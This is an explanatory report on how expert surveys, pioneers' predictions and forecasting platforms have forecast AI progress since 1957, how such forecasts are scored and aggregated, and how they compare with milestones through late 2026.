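# Expert and industry forecasts of the pace of AI progress, and how they compare with what happened

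## What is forecast and how a forecast is scored

Forecasts of AI progress are estimates of when machines will reach a stated level of ability, or of how fast they are approaching it. People in the field have published them since the 1950s, and individual scientists made most of the early ones. Later forecasts came from polls at conferences, surveys of thousands of researchers, tournaments in which forecasters compete on accuracy, and standing panels of experts. The heads of AI companies also give dates in interviews and essays, and analysts extrapolate from measured trends.

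Many of these forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Others concern narrower feats, such as beating a champion at the board game Go or solving a famous problem in mathematics. Machines have now achieved many of the narrower feats, a few of them decades earlier than experts predicted. Anyone can therefore partly check the forecasts, but comparing the predicted year with the actual one is not enough.

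### Three kinds of interval

"How long until the next advance?" can mean at least three things. Usually it means the time from today to a milestone, which is a defined task or level of performance. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) combined the answers that 1,714 AI researchers gave in fall 2023 and estimated a 50% chance that, by 2047, unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The paper calls this milestone high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

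The pace of AI progress can also mean the time between two milestones. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how long the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would take, and called it slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, presents this definition alongside one from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano calls the step slow if economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

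It can also mean the doubling time of something measurable. The best-known example is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured in human working time. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that the time horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

None of these can be converted into another without extra assumptions. A doubling time, for example, gives a date for a milestone only after someone decides how long a task AI must be able to complete to reach it. A forecaster can also expect human-level AI within five years and superintelligence decades after that, and be right about the first interval but wrong about the second.

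### Which event, and which of its dates

"Major advance" is too vague to forecast, and so is AGI unless the forecaster defines it. Even the more technical labels vary in meaning. Bostrom and his fellow philosopher Vincent Müller used the name HLMI for machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. That is a much lower bar than the one Grace and colleagues set, which is doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Two surveys can therefore report dates for "HLMI" that refer to different machines. Grace and colleagues also asked about the full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined answers put FAOL at 2116, some 70 years after HLMI, although the two sound like nearly the same event.

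Even when a forecast specifies the task, it could refer to the date when the task becomes feasible, when an AI system first performs it, or when the public learns of it. In the surveys of Grace and colleagues, a task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it in under a year if it chose to, even if no lab has tried. AlphaGo, a Go program from the Google-owned company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, but as Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* (2016) recounts, the public learned of the match only from a *Nature* article on January 28, 2016. A delay of a few months matters much more for a forecast that spans a year than for one that spans decades.

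Wide use can come much later still. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in ordinary products, and when it has measurable effects on society. They cite electricity as a warning from history, since productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. But the stages are still distinct, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

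Demonstration is a more practical test than feasibility for checking forecasts, since feasibility leaves no public trace. Levermore (2023) used demonstration in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* and acknowledged that a milestone may be feasible before anyone has reached it, and that a lab may have reached one without announcing it. His count of milestones reached is therefore probably a little low.

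### Probabilities over dates

A forecast that gives only a single year doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. A fuller forecast assigns a probability to each possible date. It can be written as F(t), the probability that the milestone arrives by year t. F starts near zero and rises over time, and the median date is the year in which it crosses one half.

Few people can draw such a curve from scratch, so Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three points on it, for example the years by which the respondent saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, using a standard family called the gamma distribution, and averaged the curves. The average is an aggregate forecast, one forecast that combines those of many people. (A gamma curve always reaches 100% in the end, so the method has no room for a respondent who thinks the answer may be "never".)

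For HLMI, the averaged curve passed 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. Taken together, the researchers gave HLMI a one in ten chance of arriving within about four years of the survey, and thought it as likely to arrive after 2047 as before. News reports tend to paraphrase this poorly as "experts expect human-level AI in 2047".

### Deciding whether it happened

A forecast can be scored only after someone decides what the outcome was. Forecasters call this resolution, and a good question specifies in advance who will decide and on what evidence. For example, *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) includes a question on whether the first estimate of British GDP growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first published for the previous quarter. The Office for National Statistics release of August 13 determines the answer.

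AI milestones are rarely so clear-cut, though those in mathematics come closest. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Lean's user community certified it the next day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four tests: the formal statement matches the Riemann hypothesis, the code compiles, it proves that statement and no other, and several independent checking programs accept it.

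Yet the wording of the question matters even here. Alpöge worked with Anthropic's model Claude. In the letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he describes guiding the work to the right setting before Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The answer is yes if the question was whether anyone would prove the hypothesis, but it is arguable if the question was whether AI would do so unaided.

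Whether a survey milestone has been met is more open to interpretation. Levermore judged that 10 of 32 tasks from a 2016 survey had been achieved by February 2023, but his 90% range was 7 to 15.

### The Brier score and calibration

The usual score for a probability is the Brier score. Take the stated probability p, subtract the outcome y (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and square the result:

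(p − y)²

A 30% forecast scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the event happens and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it doesn't. The score for a set of questions is the average, and lower is better. According to Levermore, a forecaster who is always fully confident in the correct outcome scores 0, one who answers 50% every time scores 0.25, and one who picks probabilities at random scores about 0.33.

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of an event is q but announces p. Her expected score is q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so announcing a probability above or below q makes her expected score worse.

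That second term depends on the questions, which makes scores on different sets of questions hard to compare. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) illustrates this with a forecaster who always gives the correct base rate, meaning the share of such events that happen. This forecaster scores 0.25 on events that happen half the time and 0.0475 on events that happen 5% of the time, with no difference in skill. A low Brier score may just mean the questions were easy, so a fair comparison requires forecasters to have answered the same ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) makes such a comparison on 568 questions. Three language models scored between 0.161 and 0.183, while the combined forecast of users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, scored 0.084.

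Calibration, a separate property, is how closely a forecaster's percentages match how often the events happen. If she is well calibrated, about 30% of the events to which she gives a 30% chance will happen. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports a case of very poor calibration. A language model estimated its chances of settling open conjectures in geometry and analysis, then tried to settle them. Across 87 problems, it gave itself an average chance of 62% but solved nine, about 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than if it had answered 50% every time. It still ranked the problems fairly well, since in about 71% of pairs of one solved and one unsolved problem, it had given the solved one the higher chance.

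Well-calibrated forecasts can still be nearly useless. Someone who gave each of those 87 problems a 10% chance would have been almost perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.09, but would not have helped anyone choose which problems to try. Forecasts of AI milestones can fail either by getting the order about right but the years wrong, or by being right on average across a set of milestones but uninformative about each one.

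### Why early tallies lean one way

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median forecast was that AI would solve long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics in 27 years, or about 2050. The survey's example was a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), mathematicians at OpenAI announced on September 8, 2026, that 10,000 AI agents they directed had solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents ran on a model that the public could not use, so this was a demonstration and not a deployment. It came 24 years before the median date, so that date can already be judged far off.

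The Riemann hypothesis was a similar surprise to forecasters. Mowshowitz notes that the Metaculus forecast for a proof was in the 2040s as recently as July, and about 2035 just before Alpöge's announcement. He adds that this is slightly unfair to the forecasters, because many of them don't update old entries.

Forecasts that are too optimistic can take decades to prove wrong. Suppose researchers in 2023 gave a median date of 2050 for a task that AI won't achieve until 2100. An observer in 2026 can't detect the mistake, because the forecast didn't lead anyone to expect the task to be achieved by then, and it will remain plausible until 2050. A tally taken today includes forecasts that have already proved too pessimistic but misses errors like this one, so it over-represents advances that came sooner than expected.

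Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, shows that even flawless forecasts can look too low when they are scored before every deadline has passed. He simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the true probability that each would occur by its deadline, then checked the forecaster's calibration at ten moments along the way. At every check before the last, events seemed to happen more often than forecast, because an event counts as a "yes" as soon as it occurs but can't count as a "no" until its deadline passes.

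The effect also appears in real data, where a few questions can produce it. Lehmann collected 435,259 Metaculus forecasts on 2,018 events. Including just 35 events whose deadlines were still in the future raised the observed frequency of "yes" outcomes, for given forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points.

His remedy is to exclude every question whose deadline hasn't passed, even if it already has an answer. For AI, that would discard most of the interesting forecasts. Where forecasters gave a probability for each year, he prefers to use those, because an analyst can then look up the probability that each milestone would be reached by now and score every milestone, reached or not. Levermore came close to this by picking a cutoff five and a half years after the survey and scoring all 32 tasks, including the 22 that hadn't been achieved.

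The 2050 date was off by 24 years however the milestones are sampled, but the bias weakens the argument that a handful of such misses shows experts are always too slow. One early arrival doesn't prove bad calibration either, since a forecast with its median in 2050 still puts some probability before 2027. Calibration depends on how much probability the forecasts gave to early arrivals and how often such arrivals occurred across the whole set of milestones.

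### Dates for comparison

This report uses the following advances in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, as reference points for the forecasts. Hindsight influenced the selection. For example, few people in 2017 would probably have included the transformer.

- October 2012: a neural network from the University of Toronto won the yearly ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. With five guesses per picture it missed 15.3%, against 26.2% for the next team, according to the results page from ImageNet (2012). The organizers released the full results on October 13.
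- March 2016: AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one, as Engelking (2016), in *Go, Go AlphaGo*, reported.
- June 2017: researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all later language models.
- May 2020: OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model that could pick up many tasks from a few examples in its prompt.
- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT.
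- September 2024: OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers.
- July 2025: systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.
- September 8, 2026: OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes solution. In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company dates the question back roughly 90 years.
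- November 20, 2026: Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It ran to 17 million lines, likely more Lean code than people had ever written, by the estimate of Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

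## Predictions and polls from 1957 to 2013

### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

On November 14, 1957, the economist Herbert Simon spoke at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. He had written the talk with Allen Newell, his partner in building some of the first AI programs. The talk, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music in which critics found real aesthetic value. It also predicted that within the same period most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

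None of this happened by 1967. The best chess programs of 1968 played well below master level, according to AGIRecord, an online catalog of AI predictions. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. One chess player recalls in Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* that he laughed at the chess prediction when he heard it because he "knew too much about chess".

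On a generous reading, the theorem prediction came true at about the same time. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. People had posed the conjecture, so the program only had to prove it. The date for music depends on who judges. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by the composer David Cope's program for genuine Bach, but an audience's judgment is not the same as that of critics. The psychology prediction never came true. Computer models became common in the field, but most of its theories still don't take that form. The three predictions with a plausible date therefore took about 40 years each.

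Simon was vaguer in the talk about when machines would match the whole range of human thought, but in 1960 he wrote that within 20 years they would be able to do any work a person could do. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, thinks people exaggerate this forecast, because in the same passage Simon expected humans to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some problem solving and face-to-face services. That only partly weakens the forecast, because people can have a comparative advantage in a job even if machines are better at every job, as long as the machines' lead is smallest there. Simon was still predicting that machines would be able to do all human work by 1980, but not that they would do all of it more cheaply than people, which the HLMI definition of Grace and colleagues also requires.

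Other pioneers were as hopeful. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be taking over the hardest problems of science by 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years, so his date had slipped by 16 years in the eight years between forecasts. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The most notorious forecast of the period may not be real. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser found many errors elsewhere in the article, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

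There were skeptics too. At a 1961 panel, Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually do, and John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long he would have to wait. Muehlhauser found that most early AI papers gave no timetable, and he suspects that skeptics had less reason to write about the subject.

### The Delphi method

RAND says its researchers originated the Delphi method in the late 1940s as a way to question a group of experts privately. The experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. The organizers summarize the answers, send the summary back and ask everyone to reconsider, then repeat the process. Because the experts never debate face to face, nobody has to defend a position taken in public or give way to a forceful speaker.

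Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, used the Delphi method to look up to 50 years ahead. They approached about 150 people, 82 of whom answered at least one questionnaire. Roughly half of those 82 were RAND staff or consultants. The six panels included one on scientific breakthroughs and one on automation. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and on average 14 or 15 panelists responded in each round.

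The science panel first listed inventions that its members thought were urgently needed and feasible within 50 years, and the organizers cut the list to 49. In the second round, each expert estimated how likely each invention was to arrive in each of a series of periods. The organizers used these estimates to find the year by which each expert gave the invention a 50% chance of having arrived, then took the median of those years. In the third round, they reported where the panel agreed and asked dissenters for their reasons. In the fourth, they shared those reasons and asked for estimates again.

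The panel's answers could change by decades. The median date for the wide use of drugs that change personality moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983, and the middle half of the answers narrowed from 1984–2050 to 1980–2000. Closer agreement did not necessarily mean the answers were more accurate. Gordon and Helmer also could not say how much of the shift came from the feedback, because they had reworded the question and the panel's membership had changed.

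The experts expected automated translation far too soon. The science panel placed it before reliable weather forecasts, which had a median date of 1975. Two years after the study, an official American committee found that no machine could translate general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of one that could. Good general-purpose translation came with neural networks in the 2010s, about 40 years later than the panel expected.

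The automation panel predicted dates for 25 developments, which Gordon and Helmer listed in order of median date. Office automation that would displace a quarter of the workforce came fifth. Widespread robot servants and refuse collectors came sixteenth, and a machine that could understand an IQ test printed in English and score above 150 came eighteenth. But language models began to do well on such tests in the 2020s, while household robots more versatile than a vacuum cleaner are still rare in 2026.

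In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), the British AI researcher Donald Michie described the mistake behind this kind of ranking. He pointed out that everyone is a grandmaster at moving around and handling objects, but because people use these skills without thinking, they assume the tasks are simple.

### Michie's 1972 poll

In the same article, Michie reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. They were asked how many years would pass before a computing system showed "intelligence at adult human level", but apparently not how confident they were in their answers. The answers were 5, 10, 20, 50 or more than 50 years. According to Muehlhauser's figures, about 27% chose 20 years or less, 32% chose 50 years and 42% chose more than 50.

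The first group was wrong by 1992, but Grace (2015) observed in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three quarters of the respondents had not yet been proved wrong. The 50-year predictions were for 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, and few people would have said that ChatGPT had the intelligence of an adult. Whether those respondents were off by a few years or by many depends on the standard used to judge AI from 2026 onward. The largest group cannot yet be shown to have guessed too early.

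These computer scientists were much more cautious than the pioneers who had published dates. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a later collection that contains six public predictions from before 1980. All six put human-level AI less than 30 years away, which was the median for the whole collection. If early predictions were no different from later ones, each would have had a one in two chance of falling below the median, and the probability of all six doing so would be (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. The poll's respondents may have been more cautious partly because the field had been through several disappointments by 1972. Michie wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress, and that one could only collect subjective opinions.

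Researchers kept asking about narrower goals. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, ran a Delphi study that asked AI experts when hypothetical products would reach the prototype and commercial stages. Public forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive became scarce, however. Muehlhauser counted only three by individuals in the collection between 1971 and 1992, all extrapolated from the growth of computing power.

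### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

The collection began at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Two of its researchers searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analyzed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI.

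Armstrong first reduced each prediction to a single year. If the forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if the forecaster gave a year by which AI had a 50% chance of arriving, he used that. For a survey he used the median answer, so a poll of dozens of people counted as one prediction. If someone predicted only when a partial or superintelligent AI would arrive, he used that date without adjusting it.

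The predicted dates often differed by 50 years or more, but 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) put AI 16 to 25 years after they were made. The 15 predictions that had already failed clustered similarly. One explanation is that 20 years is close enough to make a researcher's work sound important but too far off for anyone to disprove the forecast during that researcher's career. The evidence that people have always said 20 years is weak, however, because most of the predictions come from a short span of recent years.

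Another popular theory, the Maes–Garreau law, holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. If the law held, young forecasters would also put AI much further away than old ones. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, later tested this on its cleaned-up version of the data, with 65 predictions, and found almost no correlation between age and predicted time to AI (−0.017).

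Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was based on an error, as they acknowledged. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column separating experts from non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about the method behind each prediction, in which "expert authority" meant that the prediction rested on expert intuition alone. An expert who gave reasons was therefore counted as a non-expert. Several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were counted in both groups.

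Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecasters' occupation. Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Half of the predictions in that last group were more than 75 years ahead. The data are sparse, but the groups seem to differ. Most of the predicted dates were still in the future, so the differences can't be used to decide which group to believe.

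The paper's account of when experts forecast well has held up better. Armstrong and Sotala argued that experts do so when they get quick feedback on their guesses, and forecasters of human-level AI get almost none. They also distinguished insight from "grind", which is progress through steady work and money. Grind is fairly predictable. RAND's space panel agreed closely about the next 15 years because its members knew the timetable for space missions. For insight, Armstrong and Sotala gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem whose solution date is very hard to predict.

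### Who publishes a prediction

Collections of published predictions leave out the views of people who never published one, however carefully the predictions are coded. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons to think that these people expected AI later. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in 100, because the claim is more surprising and urgent. Optimists are also more likely to join the field.

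The way people record predictions can add to the problem. Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. The original collection included Kurzweil's side as a prediction but left out Kapor's. Similarly, if ten people write books about the year 2050 and each expects AI in a different decade, those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the others may have no reason to.

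To estimate the size of this bias, AI Impacts matched seven surveys to public statements by similar kinds of people. Three of the surveys gave median dates 7 to 23 years later than the statements, and the other four roughly agreed with them. AI Impacts concluded that the bias is probably less than a decade. That is small compared with the disagreements between forecasters, but the matching was crude and some groups had only a handful of members.

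The collection also came from a narrow set of people. By Muehlhauser's count, about 70% of the cleaned-up predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The collection can show what dates these groups gave, but not how common their views were among AI researchers or whether the field as a whole grew more optimistic.

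### Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire

A survey avoids some of this by asking people who would not otherwise have spoken up, but its results still depend on whom it asks. In 2006 the organizers of AI@50, a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, asked participants when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people who answered, 41% said in more than 50 years and another 41% said never. Three years later, 21 participants at an AGI conference gave median dates of 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam and 2045 for Nobel-quality research. (Language models could handle third-grade exams by 2023.)

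Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, tried to cover a wider range by polling four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. They asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), using a weaker definition that covers most human professions rather than every task. They told respondents to assume no major disruption to science and allowed "never" as an answer.

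| Group | Replies | 10% chance (median) | 50% chance (median) | 90% chance (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
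| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The overall median was 2040 largely because of the AGI researchers, who supplied 72 of the 170 replies. The other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050, which is why Müller and Bostrom summarized the result as 2040 to 2050. The mean was 2081 because respondents could name any year up to 5000, and a few very late answers raised it. The median and mean exclude the 4% who answered "never" to the 50% question.

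Only 31% of those invited replied, and people who thought the question foolish may have been less likely to do so. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To find out what the others thought, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents to answer, but only three did. Those three did not give noticeably later dates, though they were too few to show whether non-respondents differed. The first two groups came from conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organized, which probably helps explain the higher response rates in those groups. Müller and Bostrom said they aimed to measure perceptions rather than produce well-founded predictions. Later surveys drew on much larger lists of published researchers.

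The median date is still too far off to assess. Respondents gave a 10% chance that HLMI would exist by 2022. It did not, which was the outcome they considered 90% likely. They were also asked how soon superintelligence would follow HLMI and which approaches would contribute most to HLMI. Cognitive science was picked by 48% of respondents, and artificial neural networks came fourth with about 40%. The first invitations went out in November 2012, a month after a neural network won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin.

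## Surveys of AI researchers since 2016

In 2016, AI Impacts began the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a series of surveys larger than the poll Müller and Bostrom finished in 2013. It invites people who have published at the field's leading conferences. Katja Grace led the surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and has kept the questions almost unchanged so that she can compare the answers across years. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, the paper on the first survey was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017.

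### Invitations and questions

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues gathered about 21,800 names of researchers who had published the year before at any of five conferences or in one journal. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them and wrote to them all, but about 1,600 messages bounced. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that strong views on the dangers of AI would have less effect on who took part. A pilot had shown that offering $50 brought in substantially more replies, so they offered it to everyone. 2,778 people took part, 15% of those with a working address.

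Respondents each answer only some of the survey's questions. In 2023 each was asked about four of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, and each task drew about 250 estimates. Most respondents were also randomly assigned a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), while others were assigned one about the full automation of labor (FAOL). The published HLMI forecast therefore uses answers from 1,714 of the 2,778 respondents. Because the assignment was random, this smaller group should still represent everyone who took the survey. Some critics have taken gaps like this as a sign that respondents skipped questions they disliked, but AI Impacts replies that people who saw an ordinary question answered it 96% of the time on average.

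For each milestone, a respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half the respondents get the probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and fill in the number of years. The other half get the numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50, and fill in the probabilities. The two formats collect the same information but produce noticeably different dates, so the published forecasts combine them.

### From three points to one curve

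The gamma distribution that the analysts fit to each respondent's three points has two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ. For each respondent, a computer finds the values that bring the curve F closest to the three stated probabilities, by making this sum as small as possible:

[F(t₁) − p₁]² + [F(t₂) − p₂]² + [F(t₃) − p₃]²

Here p₁ is the probability that the respondent gave for year t₁, and so on. The aggregate forecast for any year is the plain average of everyone's curves at that year:

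F̄(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Averaging the years instead would not work, because a few people answer "never", which the 2023 analysis recorded as 100 million years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers from respondents who were asked for years. Their median answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was 50 years, but the mean was about 457,000 years.

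Suppose only two people took the survey. Ruth expects HLMI soon, Karl expects it late, and both are fairly confident. The table shows their answers in years from now and the approximate result of averaging their curves.

| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 5 | 10 | 18 |
| Karl | 30 | 60 | 110 |
| Average of the two curves | 6 | 22 | 90 |

The average reaches 50% after about 22 years. Ruth is about 95% sure that HLMI will have arrived by then, and Karl is about 95% sure that it won't have, so neither of them believes the even odds in the aggregate forecast. The midpoint between their median dates is later, at 35 years. Ruth's curve is close to its maximum by year 22 and supplies nearly all of the 50%, so Karl's exact dates matter much less. If he doubled all three of them, the average would still reach 50% after about 27 years.

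The average forecast is also wider than either person's. It takes 84 years to climb from 10% to 90%, compared with 13 for Ruth's and 80 for Karl's, because it combines each person's uncertainty with their disagreement. The real surveys' aggregate forecasts do the same, so a wide one could come from a thousand unsure people or from a thousand confident people who disagree, and it's impossible to tell which from the curve alone.

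### Median dates from 2016 to 2024

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported the first survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of the two main machine learning conferences, now called NeurIPS and ICML, and 352 replied. The aggregate forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance within nine years (by 2025) and a 50% chance within 45 (by 2061). Müller and Bostrom's respondents had said 2040 three years earlier, but they were judging a much easier milestone, so the later date doesn't show that researchers had become more pessimistic. In 2017 the computer scientist Toby Walsh put almost the same question to other specialists. The median answer was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists.

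In late 2019 a partly different team repeated the survey. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) wrote to 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences. Of the 524 who replied, 214 left the forecasting questions blank. The rest gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060. The definition was looser than ESPAI's, since machines had to beat the median paid worker at only 90% of economically relevant tasks. The forecast was almost the same as in 2016, although an easier milestone should have brought an earlier date.

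Zhang and colleagues also asked the 352 people from 2016 the original question again, and could match 49 people's answers to the ones they had given about three years earlier. Most surveys of AI researchers question different people each time, so a change in the result can come from a change in who replied. Among these 49, the median date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, so it seemed 11 years further off than before. With so few people, the shift was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that researchers had lost confidence. It does count against the idea that researchers were steadily bringing their dates forward in the years before GPT-3.

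| Survey | Replies | Response rate | HLMI answers | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 352 | 21% | 259 | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 | 20% | 289 | 2060 |
| ESPAI 2022 | 738 | 17% | 461 | 2060 |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 1,714 | 2047 |

The forecast date for HLMI barely changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and the fall of 2023. A change in who was invited is unlikely to explain the shift. The organizers invited a random half of NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2022, and every author they could reach from six venues in 2023. But when Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 respondents who had published at the two original conferences with those who hadn't, the groups' median dates for HLMI differed by only about three months. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, at least among the respondents who gave years, for whom the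 difference between the two surveys was highly significant.

So researchers probably did change their minds between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2022 survey closed on August 3, about four months before the release of ChatGPT, and the 2023 survey opened after a year of rapid progress and public argument about AI. The change was much larger for the distant milestone than for the near ones. Across the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the median date moved earlier by only one year on average, and for 11 of them it moved later.

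Between 2016 and 2023, researchers' median date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier, but the year by which they gave it a 10% chance moved two years later, from 2025 to 2027. In the second of the three surveys, that year was 2029.

The fourth ESPAI went out in late 2024, and its results appeared in 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that more than 1,000 researchers took part and that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. The median in the 2023 survey was about 2050. Only a fraction of respondents are asked about each task, so the four-year difference could be noise, but there is no sign that another year of progress, including the release of o1-preview, led researchers to expect a solution earlier. OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem less than two years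 after the survey.

Another survey of AI researchers made news in November 2026. Its main finding was that more than half of those questioned want to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This is an opinion on how fast AI should advance, so it can't extend the series of forecast dates.

### How much the analysis matters

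Each step in calculating the 2047 estimate from the raw answers to the 2023 survey involved a choice. Adamczewski rewrote the analysis from scratch to find out which choices affected the result.

The gamma distribution fitted to each respondent's answers has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two of the three points but usually not all three. When the fit was difficult, the curve often matched two points at the expense of the third. One respondent's 90% chance within 150 years became 99.98% on the fitted curve. Adamczewski judged that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. He tried a different measure of error, which penalizes mistakes near 0% and 100% more heavily, and then a more flexible kind of curve that passes through all three points. Neither made much difference to the aggregate forecast. This may be because most of the original fits were acceptable,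 but he says he does not fully understand the reason.

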